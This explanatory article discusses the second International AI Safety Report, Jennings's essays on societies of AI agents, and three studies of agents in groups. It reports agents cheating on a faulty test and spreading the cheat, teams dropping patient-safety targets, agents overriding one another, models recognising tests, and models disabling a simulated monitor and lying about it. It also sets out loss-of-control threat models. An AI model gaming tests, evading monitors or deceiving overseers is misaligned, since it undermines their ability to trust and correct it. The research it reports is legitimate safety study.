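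Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected. Their clearest measure came from software, where AI agents could complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour with an 80% success rate, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months, and if that continued, agents would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

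Success fell quickly as tasks got longer. Models that completed half of the two-and-a-half-hour tasks completed fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones. Bengio and colleagues called AI's abilities "jagged" because models did well on some hard tasks and failed at easier ones. A pop-up advert on a website could derail an agent's whole task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

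The report also lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving maths problems that need new insight. That item is now out of date, because in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Bengio and colleagues used four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI still needs a lot of human help and makes things up. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They thought all four scenarios were plausible and found little agreement about which was most likely, which leaves governments preparing for very different futures at the same time.

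The evidence of harm had grown. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. New research from the US and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. There was also early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

Safety testing had become harder because models recognised tests more often, a problem the first Key Update had already noted, and exploited loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Bengio and colleagues judged risk management methods to be "improving but insufficient". Because some safeguards will fail, they also discussed how societies could absorb and recover from the damage, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. They found little evidence about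 which of these measures work.

### AI agents, alone and together

Bengio and colleagues considered agents riskier than chatbots because an agent may act on a mistake before anyone notices, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it.

Several agents working together can fail in further ways. If a lead agent divides a review of scientific research among several others and one makes a mistake, the rest may build on it. Agents that run on the same underlying model may also fail in the same way. Agents with different goals can conflict, and in one study they failed to manage a shared resource because what suited each agent was bad for the group. When harm results, it may be hard to work out which agent caused it and who should be liable.

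This discussion is short, and Bengio and colleagues said that evidence of such failures in real use was still limited. They cited older research on multi-agent systems, including a 2004 paper on trust by Sarvapali Ramchurn (also a senior adviser), Dong Huynh and Jennings. But they said it was "unclear" how far such work applies to modern agents, which are often built on language models.

### Jennings's comment on the report

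Jennings discussed the report in a few paragraphs of his university newsletter for February 2026. This is his fullest known comment on any edition.

Jennings called AI "one of the most consequential technologies of our time" and said he could see many benefits from it. He thought it vital to have an evidence-based assessment that gives people a shared understanding of what AI can do, what its risks are and how to reduce them. He was "delighted" to have been involved as a senior adviser, but he did not say what he had read or suggested.

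Jennings wanted a shared evidence base because, he argued, people who work together from the same understanding of AI can make well-informed choices about it. He connected this to Loughborough, where he and the university's director of IT had written about using AI responsibly. He thought individuals, organisations and countries all have a part in this.

Jennings also said, accurately, that the report concludes that choices by "developers, governments, institutions and communities" will shape the course of AI. Bengio and colleagues name the same four groups in their conclusion and say that the path of general-purpose AI is not fixed.

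However, Jennings picked out the more hopeful part of that conclusion. Just before it, Bengio and colleagues describe the main challenge as deep uncertainty about where AI is heading. In their account, good choices matter but do not give anyone full control of the outcome, because AI's effects also depend on technical breakthroughs nobody can predict and on changing economic conditions. Jennings left out this uncertainty and the judgement that current safeguards are insufficient.

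Jennings also described the report, somewhat loosely, as "backed by" more than 30 countries and international organisations. They nominated experts who gave technical feedback, but the report's disclaimer covers governments too.

Much of Jennings's wording in the newsletter closely follows the report, especially Bengio's foreword. The newsletter is therefore good evidence that he supports the project and its purpose, but weaker evidence of his views on any particular risk, as he did not discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

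### His essays on AI societies

Jennings said much more about his own ideas in two essays in August and September 2026. He wrote the first after winning the Research Excellence Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the second for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. As far as is known, neither is a comment on the International AI Safety Report.

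In *The Age of AI Societies*, Jennings (2026) predicted that the next breakthrough would come from "understanding intelligent societies" rather than from smarter agents. He argued that people debating AI agents wrongly assume that once individual systems are capable enough, the rest is mostly engineering.

Jennings distinguished cognitive intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from social intelligence, which agents need to deal with others. An agent that buys parts for a company has to negotiate with suppliers and banks. A healthcare assistant has to coordinate with doctors, patients and insurers. Even with one very clever central system, these parties would still know and want different things, and each would still want to keep control of its own decisions.

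Jennings compared this with human history, writing that civilisation came from many people learning to cooperate, specialise and build institutions, rather than from one exceptionally intelligent person. He wanted researchers to ask how a team should share out responsibility, how agents that have never met can trust each other, and how people can stay properly involved. He thought his field had worked on such problems for decades, and that although the technology of today's agents is new, "the underpinning science is not". He was much more confident here than Bengio and colleagues, who had left open whether the older research still applies.

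Jennings's September article, *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it’s artificial societies*, described a future in which millions of agents act for people and companies. A person's agent might negotiate a mortgage with a bank's agent, then arrange surgery with a hospital's. Jennings thought it unhelpful to divide the future into utopia or catastrophe, because the more interesting possibility is "messier". He had earlier complained that the public debate was too gloomy, and now he also rejected the opposite extreme. He cited an experiment involving OpenAI and the technology platform Hugging Face as a warning that groups of agents can be harder to predict than any single agent.

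Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a person) may arrive through societies of agents rather than as a single mind.

### How sensible agents can make a bad system

One of Jennings's examples is a supply chain in which separate agents represent the manufacturer, suppliers, transport and warehouses. Each agent might do exactly what its designers wanted, but the whole system could still behave badly.

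In this invented example, customers normally buy 100 units a week, and every agent in the chain orders 100. One week customers buy 105. No agent can predict whether the rise will last, so each adds a 10% safety margin to the order it receives before passing it on. The next week sales return to 100, and each agent orders less while it uses up its spare stock.

| Units | Normal week | Week of the rise | Week after |
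|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Shop's agent orders | 100 | 116 | 90 |
| Wholesaler's agent orders | 100 | 127 | 78 |
| Manufacturer's agent orders | 100 | 140 | 65 |

The figures in the table are rounded. When sales rise 5%, orders to the manufacturer's supplier rise 40% and then fall to 65 units. The supplier might hire workers one week and have nothing for them to do the next. Yet over the three weeks it receives orders for 305 units, exactly the number that customers bought, and nobody ordered too much in total.

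Each agent's margin is reasonable, since running out of stock is expensive. But each agent sees only the order it receives and treats its neighbour's margin as real demand. If the shop shared its sales figures, every agent could see that demand had risen by only five units. A more intelligent wholesaler might guess this by itself, but better information would help even a simple one. This is Jennings's point about interaction, although human managers cause the same problem, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

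### Three studies of agents in groups

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested whether agents behave differently in groups. All of them came out after Jennings's August essay.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

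When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

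This strongly supports Jennings, because the same model with the same rule behaved very differently depending on what other agents did. But the choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the main figures may not hold for other models.

Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests was enough to lead 30 of 68 to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped a lot in some experiments, but once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

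In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked at safety in teams whose members all shared a goal. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The researchers wanted to see which target the agents would give up. They compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

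Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team will perform.

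Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. An AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts after the researchers told it how each run ended, so that figure may be less exact than it looks. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

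Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This is directly relevant to Jennings's question about how teams should share responsibility, though the tests covered only Anthropic's models.

In the third study, the agents served different people, which is closer to the world Jennings describes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could send each other messages.

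| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI computing | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as teams did. Some teams failed because their members did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents overrode one another or made unsupported claims about people.

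The central system that Jennings rejected, a single agent, did better than the teams in all four settings, but a hospital and an insurer may not want the same agent to act for both of them. Some teams also overtook the single agent when they were given better rules. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%.

The three studies support Jennings's claim that groups of agents need study in their own right, but they do not show that groups are a harder problem than individual intelligence. Some of the fixes were quite simple, which suggests that part of the work is engineering after all. But a fix that worked in one setting could fail in another. Appointing a team leader helped agents share a computing budget but made almost no difference to group bookings, which is a good argument for the more general science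 Jennings wants.

All of this evidence comes from simulations with at most a few hundred agents, whereas he imagines millions. It is also weak evidence for or against his prediction that the next breakthrough will come from understanding societies. Large groups of agents have already done important work, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. But those agents worked for one company on one problem, and their success does not show how much was due to good organisation and how much to a very capable model.

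### The risk from one very capable system

Bengio and colleagues give much more space to loss of control than to failures among groups of agents. Their definition of loss of control covers "one or more" AI systems, but most of the discussion concerns what a single system could do and whether it would do it.

The second International AI Safety Report sets out three conditions for the most serious loss-of-control scenarios. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include deceiving people, planning over long periods and copying itself to other computers. The setting matters because an AI system with access to cloud computing could do things that a customer service chatbot could not.

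A harmful tendency can develop even when no other agents are involved. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, although it had seemed to work perfectly in training. In another laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done.

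If this is the main danger, better rules for societies of agents might not be enough, because trust, reputation and negotiation work best when no participant can ignore the rules. A system that could deceive its monitors and resist shutdown might evade the other agents as well as the people in charge.

The evidence for such a system is limited, however. Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and researchers usually caught their attempts at deception. Experts disagreed about future systems, and some thought loss of control could lead to human extinction. Jennings may be right that catastrophe is an unhelpful way to frame the whole future of AI, but the likelihood of this particular catastrophe is a separate question.
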